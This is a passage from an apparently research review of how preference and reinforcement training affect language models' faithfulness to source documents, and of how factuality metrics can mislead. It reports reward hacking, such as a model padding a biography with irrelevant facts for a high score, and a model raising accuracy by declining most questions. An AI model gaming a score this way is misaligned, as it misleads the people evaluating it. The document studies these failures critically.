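The untrained Llama model did about as badly with true passages as with altered ones, so conflict with memory can't explain most of its failures on ConFiQA. GPT-4o's drop from 79.6% with true passages to 42.7% with altered ones is a much clearer sign of reliance on memory. Untrained models also scored much higher in Si and colleagues' test than in Bi and colleagues' original one. On the one-step questions, for example, GPT-4o scored 52.2%, compared with 12.1% in the original test. Si and colleagues accepted any response that contained the passage's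 answer, while Bi and colleagues rejected those that also gave the true answer. Differences in the prompt may also have affected the scores.

A second check comes from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which proposes a method for directing a model's attention to conflicting statements. With Llama-3.1-8B, *Context-DPO* raised exact-match accuracy on ConFiQA's one-step questions from 49.0% to 76.7%, but on FaithEval only from 53.1% to 53.7%. CANOE reached 77.7% and 56.3% on the same two tests, so its advantage was much smaller here. With Qwen3-8B, the *Context-DPO* scores were within 0.3 points of the untrained model's on every test, which looks more like a failed training run than evidence about the method.

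The evidence on long passages comes mainly from CARE. Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 rose from 44.5 to 59.8 on four question sets from LongBench, a benchmark of long texts. Nearly all of the gain was on three sets of multi-step questions, one of which comes from the same source as the fine-tuning data. On the fourth set, which covers single documents from several fields, Llama's score rose only from 45.6 to 49.9, and the two Qwen models gained just over one point each.

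*CTRL-RAG* also did well with 30 documents per question, most of them irrelevant. During training, the benefit that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got from documents grew by six percentage points, while its accuracy without them stayed about the same, so it had learned to use its sources better without forgetting what it knew.

Finding the relevant document among irrelevant ones is easier than deciding between two that disagree. If one passage gives Perth as Australia's capital and another gives Canberra, a model can't follow both. CANOE calls one of its four types of examples "inconsistent", but these mix passages from different questions that needn't contradict each other, so the model only has to ignore the irrelevant ones. FaithEval has a task with inconsistent passages, but Si and colleagues used only its altered ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CARE may still hallucinate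 when its input is ambiguous or contradictory.

### When the passage lacks the answer

A faithful model should also indicate when the passage doesn't contain the answer. If the passage about Australia described only the climate, the model should reply that the passage doesn't name the capital, or at least make clear that "Canberra" comes from outside the passage.

*Context-DPO* and CANOE don't train a model to say that a passage lacks the answer, because all their passages support an answer. In CANOE, such a reply would always lose the reward for correctness. Their training might even make a model more likely to pick some name or number from the passage, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues' classifier did when it changed Helmut Kohl's age to 39.

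The tests don't show whether this happens. In FollowRAG, the retrieved passages sometimes lack the answer, but Si and colleagues count any response that contains the known answer as correct. A model therefore gets full credit for answering correctly from memory and none for saying that the answer is missing. FaithEval includes a task with unanswerable questions, which would be a better test, but they did not include that task in their evaluation.

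Some abstentions are also mistakes. When asked what Greeks say when they break plates, Qwen2.5-7B answered before CANOE training that the passages didn't mention it. After the training, it answered "Opa!", which appeared in a passage about an episode of an American sitcom. A useful test would therefore include passages with and without the answer, and count unnecessary abstentions as well as invented answers.

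### Should a model follow a passage it has reason to doubt?

Bi and colleagues recommend making this kind of alignment a standard part of training. Models' knowledge goes out of date, and many uses of RAG require the model to follow particular documents strictly. If a company changes its refund policy, its chatbot should give the new one, however often the old one appeared in the training data. A model that overrides passages whenever they contradict its memory will reject corrections along with errors, and the user may not be able to tell which it has rejected.

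Tan and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that their reward may penalize a model for giving a correct answer that contradicts a false document. If the document marked as supporting wrongly names Perth, "Canberra" becomes less likely with the document than without it, so it gets no document reward, while "Perth" gets a large one. Multiplying by correctness cancels the reward for "Perth" but still gives "Canberra" nothing. Tan and colleagues suggest that future methods balance the model's memory against the documents when the documents are unreliable.

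The danger is greater if someone plants a false passage where the search program will find it. ConFiQA already measures this in a way, because its passages are false. After training, Llama2 followed them on 92.3% of the one-step questions, repeating a falsehood each time. The checks on TruthfulQA and the questions without passages don't offer much reassurance, because they show that the model still has the true answer in memory, but not that it would give that answer when a passage contradicts it.

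Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without special training, rejected some passages that contradicted what they knew, such as one crediting the BBC with developing macOS. Training on altered passages makes models less likely to reject such passages, but doesn't teach them when they should. In both *Context-DPO* and CANOE, the response counted as correct always follows the passage.

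Some altered passages contain evidence of the alteration. The Portballintrae article still mentions the town of Kars and President Erdogan, so a careful reader would suspect that the country should be Turkey. A summarizer trained to write "Portballintrae" anyway is faithful to the altered name but ignores the rest of the article.

Bi and colleagues' position seems right for a system that answers from documents its operator has chosen and checked. It is much harder to defend for open web search, where anyone could have written the retrieved passage. The same model may serve both purposes, so it would need to learn to tell which case applies from its instructions or from evidence about the source.

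Part of the disagreement disappears if the model attributes the claim, for example by answering, "According to this passage, the capital is Perth, but I would expect it to be Canberra." This answer reports the source correctly and warns the reader. *Context-DPO* discourages such answers because its chosen responses state the altered fact without attribution. This one would also fail under Bi and colleagues' scoring because it mentions the true answer. It would be easy to use attributed answers as the chosen responses and to accept them in the scoring.

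## Does training teach checking the source or spotting the edit?

Altered documents can also show what a model has learned from factual-error negatives. Training may teach *checking*, where the model's preference between two texts depends more on what the source contains. If we then alter the source so that the rejected text becomes true, the preference should reverse. Training may instead teach *edit-spotting*, where the model learns what rejected texts tend to look like and prefers the same text whatever the source contains. It could also do some of each, so we need to measure how much of training's effect on the preference depends on the source.

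### Splitting the preference into two parts

The Bettisfield summary is a poor example here. Bettisfield is in Flintshire, so an article that puts the owl there would make both summaries true. Cheshire is a separate county and works better. Let $A$ be the original article and $B$ a copy in which the owl turns up in Cheshire. Summary $a$ names Flintshire and summary $b$ names Cheshire. The model's preference for $a$ over $b$ under each article is

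$$G_A = \log p(a \mid A) - \log p(b \mid A), \qquad G_B = \log p(a \mid B) - \log p(b \mid B).$$

We can split these into a text-only part $T$ and a source-dependent part $S$:

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}(G_A + G_B), \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(G_A - G_B),$$

so that $G_A = T + S$ and $G_B = T - S$. $T$ is the preference for $a$ that remains whichever article the model reads, and $S$ is the amount by which the article shifts it. The model ranks the summaries correctly under both articles only if $S$ is larger than $|T|$.

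Suppose the model gives the county named in the article a probability of 0.5 and the other county 0.2, whichever article it reads, and the rest of the sentence makes no difference. Then $G_A$ is 0.92, $G_B$ is −0.92, $T$ is zero and $S$ is 0.92. When the model is trained with DPO on the usual single pair, which prefers $a$ under $A$, the loss depends only on the change in $G_A$, so raising $T$ by 2 lowers it as much as raising $S$ by 2. But if $T$ rises by 2, $G_B$ becomes 1.08, and the model prefers the Flintshire summary even when the article says Cheshire.

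Over a whole dataset, the text-only part helps only if the rejected texts have something in common, as they do when a program has edited every rejected text and none of the chosen ones. A rule that scores each text by how edited it looks could then rank every pair correctly without using the sources.

### What an edit leaves behind

Such a rule could rely on several cues. A swapped name may fit its sentence awkwardly, as in "found emaciated in RSPCA", or be rarer than the original. The rejected text may also be longer, or it may contain another writer's style, which *TrueBrief* suggests as a possible reason that heavy rewriting stopped helping.

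Length alone can be enough to tell false answers from true ones. HaluEval, a popular benchmark, mixes ordinary ChatGPT answers with ones that ChatGPT made false on purpose. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that in the question-answering part, the false answers average 66 characters and the ordinary ones 14. About 90% of the ordinary answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Labeling answers below that length true and the rest false would therefore give a balanced accuracy of about 92%.

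*PARALLAX* (2026) measured such cues with a classifier that reads only the answer. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.71 on MedHallu, a medical set. On HaluEval, reading the source as well could therefore raise the AUC by at most 0.02. Running the same check on preference pairs before training would take little compute.

A high score could come from traces of editing in the text or from facts the classifier has already learned. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations on FEVER, a set of claims that annotators wrote and often altered to make them false. A classifier given only the claim chose the right label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. In a smaller classifier, replacing pretrained word embeddings, which carry some knowledge of the world,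 with random ones lowered accuracy only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of the signal evidently came from wording. For example, 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were false.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) attributes FEVER's problem to how artificially its claims were written. *AmbiFC* (2021), which uses claims based on real information needs, found that predicting the label without the evidence was much harder than on earlier datasets. This somewhat supports using natural errors as negatives. A model may still learn to spot them without checking the source, though, because a model's own errors can differ in length or style from the texts chosen over them.

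### Two documents and two summaries

Researchers can remove text-only cues by using both articles in training, with $a$ as the preferred summary for article $A$ and $b$ as the preferred summary for article $B$. A rule based only on the summaries gives each summary the same score in both comparisons. If it scores one summary higher than the other, it gets one comparison right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. If it scores them equally and guesses, it still averages 50%.

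The design also changes what DPO rewards. With β = 0.5, the losses in the owl example are:

| Effect of training | $G_A$ | $G_B$ | Loss on the single pair | Average loss on both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | −0.92 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Text-only part rises by 2 | 2.92 | 1.08 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Source-dependent part rises by 2 | 2.92 | −2.92 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Learning to check the source and learning to spot the edit look identical on the single pair. A preference based only on the text makes the combined loss on both pairs higher than it was before training.

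Schuster and colleagues used this design as a test. For each FEVER claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second evidence stating a contrary fact. For "Tim Roth is an English actor", for instance, they wrote a claim that Roth is American and evidence supporting it. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four combinations, and each claim is true in one of the two that include it. Three fact-checking models that had scored 80.8% to 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims scored 55.9% to 58.7% on the new test, where guessing gives 50%.

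All three models had received the evidence during training, but this had not taught them to use it reliably. Some of the drop may have occurred because many of the new sentences contradict well-known facts. To weaken the link between telltale phrases and labels, Schuster and colleagues also retrained two of the models, giving more weight to claims in which such a phrase came with a different label than usual. This raised the two models' scores by just over three points, to 59.3% and 61.6%, so they evidently still did not use the evidence reliably.

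The balanced design still allows two shortcuts. In the owl example, a model could look for the summary's county anywhere in the article and ignore what happened there. Naming both counties in both articles would prevent this. In $A$ the bird could be found in Flintshire and treated in Cheshire, and in $B$ the reverse. The model could also match an edited-looking summary with an edited-looking article. Using two real articles about similar rescues would avoid that, but their summaries would then differ in more than one word.

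### Taking the source away

A more direct test is to train with the sources removed. The model can't learn source-dependent preferences from this data, so any improvement must come from what it learns from the text alone. The clearest example comes from models that answer questions about images.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well on MMHalBench, a hallucination test, or slightly better. Standard DPO had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have caused. Still, the result shows that a preference dataset about images can train a model just as well without them.

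Their remedy adds a loss that compares the same response under two images:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ is a small random crop of it. A preference that depends only on the response cancels out, because the same response appears on both sides. With this loss and another that keeps the chosen response likely, Bunny's score rose to 2.96, and its hallucination rate fell to 0.42, compared with 0.56 under ordinary DPO. On another benchmark, the share of objects in the images that it mentioned fell from 74.1% to 67.4%, so part of the improvement may be caution.

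With this loss, the model could learn a new shortcut and make every response less likely whenever the image looks cropped. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) raises the same concern about edited images and solves it with the balanced design, which trains the model to prefer each image when it comes with its own text. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses two images with a correct response for each, and chooses the dataset image most similar to the first as the second. News articles could be paired in the same way.

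Using an article may be easier for a language model than using an image was for Bunny, so the result may not carry over to summaries. *Poolwise* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. It attached the wrong prompts to responses and scored the results with reward models. Whether a response had its own prompt mattered 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was, so these models clearly did not score the response alone. But detecting that an answer belongs to a different question is much easier than detecting that one county in an article has changed.

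Song and colleagues ran the closest test for summarizers. When an altered article contained an unexpected name, BART and PEGASUS were almost as reluctant to use it after training on Cao and Wang's negatives as they were before. This is what we would expect if the training teaches models to spot the edit rather than check the source, at least for these old models.

### When the shortcut is in the question

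*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* shows in a training experiment how readily a language model can learn the wrong rule. The researchers used GRPO to train a model to answer a question if the passage contained the answer and to abstain otherwise, rewarding correct answers and justified abstentions.

In one version of the data, the answerable questions all required several steps and the unanswerable ones all required a single step. A second version reversed this. In a third, each question appeared with both kinds of passage. These are the error rates of Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

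| Training data | Several steps: answers without evidence | Several steps: abstains despite evidence | One step: answers without evidence | One step: abstains despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Only multi-step questions answerable | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Only one-step questions answerable | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both passages for every question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

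The model trained on mismatched data mostly learned to recognize the kind of question. Recognizing the question no longer worked when the data included both passages for every question, and the model then gave far fewer unsupported answers, with slightly more unnecessary abstentions.

Mismatched training doesn't always teach the shortcut, and it improved Qwen3-4B, though less than paired training did. Before this training, the model made the right choice under both passages for 44.1% of multi-step questions. Mismatched training raised this to 56.1% or 58.4%, depending on the version, and paired training raised it to 68.8%.

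In paired training, only the unanswerable passages had been altered, so the model might have learned to abstain whenever a passage looked edited. The results on ConFiQA, which was not in the training data, are evidence against this. Some of its passages are altered but still contain an answer. Paired training raised Llama's unnecessary abstentions only from 18.5% to 19.2% on these passages, but from 3.8% to 9.1% on unaltered ones. If Llama had learned to distrust edited passages, its abstentions should have risen more on the altered passages.

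This experiment trained models to decide whether to answer, using rewards instead of preference pairs. But it is still the best evidence that the composition of the data determines whether a model learns to use its source.

### Cancelling style

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, models answer from memory after training on a set of documents, so the prompt contains no source. The chosen response is the reference answer, and the rejected one is the model's own. The method treats the preference gap between them as the sum of a part due to facts and a part due to style, and tries to cancel the part due to style.

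A judge model first decides whether each rejected response is factually wrong. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, only about 33% were. On AToKE, which concerns facts that change over time, the figure was 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining pairs differ only in style. The method reverses the preference in those pairs and gives each of them the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual error. If two pairs out of five have one, $w$ is 2/3. The two factual pairs push toward the reference style with a total force of 2, and the three reversed pairs push back with 3 × 2/3, which is also 2. What remains is the push toward correct facts.

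On QuALITY, accuracy before preference training was 56.2%. Standard DPO with its usual settings lowered it to 52.8%, and tuned versions never gained more than 0.6 points. Correcting for length alone gave 57.3%, and cancelling style gave 59.2%. On AToKE, standard DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the new method raised it to 98.2%.

The most informative comparison on QuALITY keeps only the pairs with a real factual error and reverses none of them. Accuracy was 55.8%, slightly below the starting point, even though the judge had rated every rejected response false. The factual pairs contain the same style difference as the others, so discarding mislabelled pairs doesn't remove that cue.

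These numbers come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the method's results on QuALITY had a standard deviation of 1.75 points over three seeds. The lead over the length correction is therefore uncertain, but the effect on AToKE is too large to be noise. The cancellation also depends on the style difference being about the same in every pair, and it is exact only at the start of training. The two-document design doesn't depend on either condition, but it requires a source to alter.

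### Pairs that differ only in the verdict

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) build preference pairs without style differences. They train a verifier that splits a long answer into claims, searches for evidence and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. For the DPO stage, they use cases where the model found sufficient evidence but gave the wrong label. The rejected response is the model's original output, and the chosen response is a copy, including the searches and evidence, with only the labels corrected. The loss counts only the words of the verdict.

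Of the 794 pairs, 405 change a false "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 do the reverse. A model that always favoured "unsupported" would get 51% of the pairs right. This is close to the balanced design, so researchers can achieve that balance without altering any documents when the response is a choice between two labels.

With Qwen2.5-7B, DPO reduced the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepted from 38.5% to 34.2%. Its macro-F1, which averages the scores for both labels, rose only from 71.8 to 72.3. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the verifier got better at rejecting unsupported claims, not just more inclined to reject. The small rise in macro-F1 suggests that both happened, since catching that many more unsupported claims without rejecting more supported ones should have raised it further. The supervised stage before DPO had a much larger effect, reducing the share of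 wrongly accepted claims from 96.7% to 38.5%.

The model could still learn that certain kinds of claim are usually false, as FEVER's classifiers did, because each claim appears with only one body of evidence. Showing each claim once with evidence for it and once with evidence against it would prevent this.

### Recognizing an error and not making one

A model that learns to check the source may still not write more accurately. DPO compares two given texts, but when the model writes, it chooses among all possible continuations. Suppose the correct county is Flintshire and the edit changes it to Cheshire. If the model gives Flintshire a probability of 0.10, Cheshire 0.02 and other wrong counties 0.88 in total, it ranks the training pair correctly but still writes the wrong county nine times out of ten.

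Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, measured a similar difference with pairs of texts about the same topic, such as two news reports or two reviews of a paper. Qwen-3-8B scored an F1 of 75.1 when it was shown one sentence from each text and asked whether the two conflicted, but 18.5 when it had to find all the conflicts in the full texts. Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3 and 48.6. These scores exaggerate the difference, because guessing does fairly well on a yes-or-no question and very badly at extraction. But a summarizer that checks its own claims has to do the harder task, because nobody tells it which sentence of the article to compare.

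They then trained four small models to extract the conflicts. For DPO, they tried to make sure that the rejected lists couldn't be recognized by length. Rejected lists came from a weaker model or from small edits to the correct list. When a list left out correct items or added wrong ones, the difference could be at most a quarter of the correct list's length, or one item for short lists. The largest share, 45% for conflicts, replaced correct items with wrong ones and kept the length about the same. For the edited lists, the wrong items came from the same two texts, often sentence pairs that agreed with each other. The F1 scores for conflicts were:

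| Model | Best prompt, no training | Fine-tuning on correct lists | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9 | 42.2 | 6.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 1.2 | 34.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 20.7 | 48.4 | 15.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22.7 | 50.8 | 18.6 | 39.5 |

DPO lowered the score of three of the four models. It raised all four models' scores by 6 to 14 points on finding statements on which the texts agree, but fine-tuning raised those scores by 19 to 45 points. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that a pair differing in only a few items gives a weak signal about which items are wrong.

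The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because it used a learning rate 40 times higher than DPO's and the correct lists came from language models, whose habits a fine-tuned model can imitate. But GRPO used the same learning rate as DPO and did better on conflicts for every model. Controlling for length and error type evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns to produce what it can recognize. It is also unclear what DPO taught the models, because the recognition test was run only on untrained ones.

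### Which hypothesis fits better

When only the rejected text in each pair contains injected errors, the evidence suggests that models learn to spot the edits, or more broadly that they learn from the paired texts without using the source. A model can lower the loss this way, classifiers find the cues easily, and Song and colleagues' summarizers didn't become more responsive to altered articles. Cao and Wang's in-batch control also supports this, since much of the benefit on XSum appeared without any constructed errors. No comparable result shows that one-sided pairs taught a summarizer to check the source.

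Text-only learning may still be useful. A summarizer that learns to leave out colourful details will make fewer unsupported claims about any article, even if it never compares a claim with the source. This could explain the small gains from training on edited summaries. Such gains might not extend to intrinsic errors, where the model has to choose between two equally plain names.

Models can learn to depend more on their sources when the training data requires it. Training on paired passages made models rely more on the source when deciding whether to abstain. *Context-DPO* increased reliance on the source for questions like those in its training set but did little for other kinds, so even training on altered sources doesn't guarantee a general habit of checking. There is also less evidence for the large models in current use, which already read their sources far better. They may need less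 training to check the source, or they may learn the cues that reveal an edit faster.

Nobody appears to have run several simple tests for text summarization. One would train the same model on injected-error pairs with the right articles, with no articles, and with articles from other pairs, then compare the summaries each version writes. If all three were equally faithful, the articles contributed nothing. Another would measure $T$ and $S$ before and after training, on pairs of articles that each contain both names, to show which had grown.

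Another useful test would be to leave one type of error, such as invented causes, out of training and count how often the trained model makes it. A model that had learned to check the source should make fewer errors of that type too. The nearest result is from Seethakantha and colleagues' clinical summaries, where unsupported additions fell but contradictions did not, although the counts were small. The balanced design has not yet been tried as DPO data for summaries. A fair trial would compare it with the same number of one-sided pairs, using the same articles and edits.

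## When does a higher factuality score mislead?

Most papers report a factuality or faithfulness score but don't test whether the trained model checks its source. A model can raise its score without getting better at checking, by making fewer claims, copying more of the source, or writing text that the metric overrates.

### Saying less

Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, 16 of them true, and another makes five, all true. The shorter answer has higher precision (100% versus 80%), but the longer one gives the reader 11 more true facts.

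F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a fact-checking program called SAFE, also penalizes missing facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use it in this form:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

$P$ is claim-level precision, $S$ is the number of supported claims, and $K$ is the number of supported claims a complete answer should contain. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

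| Answer | Precision | F1@20 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 claims true | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 of 5 claims true | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The long answer scores higher than the short one if $K$, the number of facts a complete answer needs, is 20, but lower if it is five. Researchers usually set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models make, so including terse models lowers it for all of them. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies by an untrained Llama model and got 0.44 for $K = 5$ but 0.33 for $K = 29$. One of the few significant gains in their comparison of training methods disappeared when $K$ rose from 20 to 23.

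In an extreme case of saying less, FAITH, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on short questions, shortened the average biography from 274 words to three. Precision rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.37, but F1@20 fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

Refusals can also make a higher score misleading. For KnowRL, another of the methods, the reported accuracy covers only the questions that the model tries to answer. Amatya and colleagues tested the published model on 500 questions and confirmed the gain, with accuracy rising from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after. But the share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

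F1@K penalizes very short answers, but it counts facts whether or not they are relevant, so a model can raise its score by padding. Amatya and colleagues trained one model with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, leaving out the part for relevance. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and added general facts about garden designers. The response scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

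It isn't clear that training made padding with irrelevant claims more common, although Amatya and colleagues describe such padding as reward hacking. In the run with the full reward, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for the trained model and 7 for the untrained one. On general instructions, it lowered precision by 15 points for the trained model and 13 for the untrained one.

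A better measure of omissions needs a list of the facts that a good answer should include. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) extracts such a list from retrieved documents and has a language model rate each fact for relevance and importance. Recall is the share of listed facts that the answer covers, optionally weighted by importance. On LongForm, a varied set of writing prompts, GPT-4o-mini had 33% precision but 7% recall. The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall, although three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact, one of its three datasets.

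The list can miss facts or include trivial ones, so this kind of recall is also only an estimate. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds that a flat list cannot represent the order or grouping of facts, which can determine whether an answer is faithful.

Omissions matter in summaries too. The hard negatives that reduced errors in chemistry abstracts also made the abstracts less relevant. Leaving a drug allergy out of a clinical summary can do as much harm as inventing one.

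### Copying more

A summarizer can also avoid errors by copying sentences from the article. Researchers call this *extractiveness* and measure it by *coverage*, the percentage of the summary's words that come from the article, and *density*, the average length of the copied passages. If 12 of the owl summary's 16 words occurred in the article, its coverage would be 75%.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested whether methods for improving faithfulness do better than copying alone would. They sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a headline dataset, into four groups by coverage and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each. These four control models show how faithful a summarizer becomes when the only change is how much its training examples copy. For each system, three annotators judged headlines for 200 articles:

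| System | Coverage | Judgments of "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Control, second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Control, third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Control, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Ordinary BART, all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Dropping the hardest training examples | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Training only on supported words | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

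Two existing methods, dropping the hardest training examples and Goyal and Durrett's training on supported words, each raised faithfulness by three to four points over ordinary BART, but both also copied more from the source. Linear interpolation between the two nearest controls gives faithfulness of about 87.8% and 87.5% at the two methods' levels of coverage, so neither method beat the controls on this dataset, though training on supported words did on WikiHow.

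Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying, but their results don't quite support this. On the line relating copying to factuality score, the extra copying by the method that drops hard examples accounts for only about 0.6 points of its 3.8-point gain. The ordinary model started well below that line, for unclear reasons. It is safer to conclude that choosing training examples with more copying would have worked just as well.

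Their selector shows that a system can be more faithful without copying more. It takes one headline from each control model, keeps those that a detector fine-tuned on human judgments accepts as faithful, and picks the one that copies least. It scored about 2.5 points above the line, and its headlines copied less than ordinary BART's and were slightly more faithful.

Copying is fine if users only want accuracy, but it is little evidence of whether the model can rephrase or combine facts correctly, which is where many errors occur. None of the methods in this test used negatives, but the same doubt applies to methods that do. Dixit, Wang and Chen's contrastive method, for example, lost its advantage after they adjusted for copying.

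### Choosing outputs by their score

Cao and Wang also tried a method that leaves the summarizer unchanged. They generated several candidate summaries and kept the one with the highest score from FactCC, the detector trained on swaps and negations. With BART on XSum, this raised the average FactCC score from 23.92 to 38.45, while QuestEval fell from 33.09 to 32.95. With PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail, FactCC rose from 44.44 to 61.04 and QuestEval also fell slightly.

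FactCC was poor at detecting factual errors on XSum. Its correlation with the share of words that annotators had marked as wrong was −0.02, compared with −0.43 for QuestEval. Its correlation with the number of errors was −0.15. Cao and Wang examined the chosen summaries and concluded that FactCC favoured some with peculiar words, without making the output more factual.

In the paper's human evaluation on XSum, judges found the chosen summary more factual than the ordinary one in 23.7% of comparisons and less factual in 4.7%, a bigger advantage than the in-batch contrastive model had. The FactCC score therefore probably exaggerated a real improvement that QuestEval did not detect. The judges also found the chosen summary less informative in 12.3% of comparisons and more informative in 3.3%.

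A metric's score reflects both how accurate a text is and the metric's mistakes. Picking the highest-scoring of several texts therefore favours accurate texts, but also texts that the metric overrates.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that scoring a text without a human-written reference means using one text generator to judge another. Such metrics give higher scores to models similar to the one underlying the metric, and can give lower scores to better texts, including human-written ones. They recommend using these metrics to diagnose how models behave, not to measure progress. Training on a metric adds to the risk. For example, GPT-4o-mini both labelled F-DPO's training data and scored the results.

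### Metrics that follow word overlap

A metric may measure something other than faithfulness even when no model has been trained on it. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied FactCC and DAE, Goyal and Durrett's detector, on 16 systems' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Both metrics correlated more strongly with density, which reflects the length of copied passages, than with human ratings. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human ratings, and DAE's was 0.76 and 0.38.

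Density also ranked the systems about as well as either metric did. The table shows how often each measure picked the system that people had rated more faithful, first for all pairs and then for pairs of systems that were both faithful and copied relatively little:

| Measure | All pairs | Faithful systems with less copying |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
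| Detector trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the faithful systems that copied less, the first three measures did worse than chance. Researchers most need a reliable metric for such systems, because they included the best summarizers of the time.

Durmus and colleagues trained the detector in the last row on FactCC's injected errors. At the same time, they trained a second part of the network to predict density from the detector's internal representation, and changed the representation to make that prediction fail. The detector got 59.2% of the harder pairs right, compared with 27.7% for a detector of the same design trained without this step. Removing a known shortcut can therefore help a great deal, although 59.2% is still not far above guessing.

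*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, a later evaluation from 2024, suggests that the problem extends beyond these two detectors. It trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. All the metrics tested did best on the summaries that were easy for this classifier, and even those that prompt a language model did poorly on the hard ones. Some of the hard summaries may have debatable labels, which would lower every metric's score.

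### How far to trust current judges

Newer language models are better judges, but their labels still differ from people's fairly often. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B's on up to 29%. If a judge mislabelled 12% of sentences and its errors were independent, it would mislabel at least one sentence in nearly half of five-sentence summaries.

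Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), which tested several judges on claims from AI search answers, two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims that both labelled. The judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims. When GPT-5.2 disagreed with this annotator, it was often stricter, rejecting 12 claims that the annotator accepted.

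Long answers are harder to check because the judge must also find the claims and the evidence. Zheng and colleagues tested verifiers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels, and measured how many unsupported claims each one accepted. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% and GPT-4.1 accepted 61%. With search, GPT-4.1 accepted 66% when used in SAFE and 50% when used in VeriScore, so adding search did not always help. Zheng and colleagues' own trained verifier did best, at 36%. The comparison is rough because each verifier splits an answer into claims differently, and only claims that match one on the human list count.

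Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore had the opposite bias and was too strict. Two of them labelled 300 claims, and where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The annotators worked from search results, as VeriScore does, and treated anything the results didn't settle as unsupported. The human labels in FaStFact-Bench may follow a different rule.

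A claim scored as "unsupported" has rarely been shown to be false. In Song, Kim and Iyyer's check of 320 claims, search results supported 55%, contradicted only 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. A model could therefore score higher by choosing well-documented facts, without making fewer false statements.

A factuality score depends on the evidence as much as on the judge. When Amatya and colleagues checked the untrained model's biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision fell from 35% to 14%. The ranking of the training methods also changed. The score also depends on which claims are extracted, and two runs of VeriScore on the same answers extracted identical lists from fewer than half of them.

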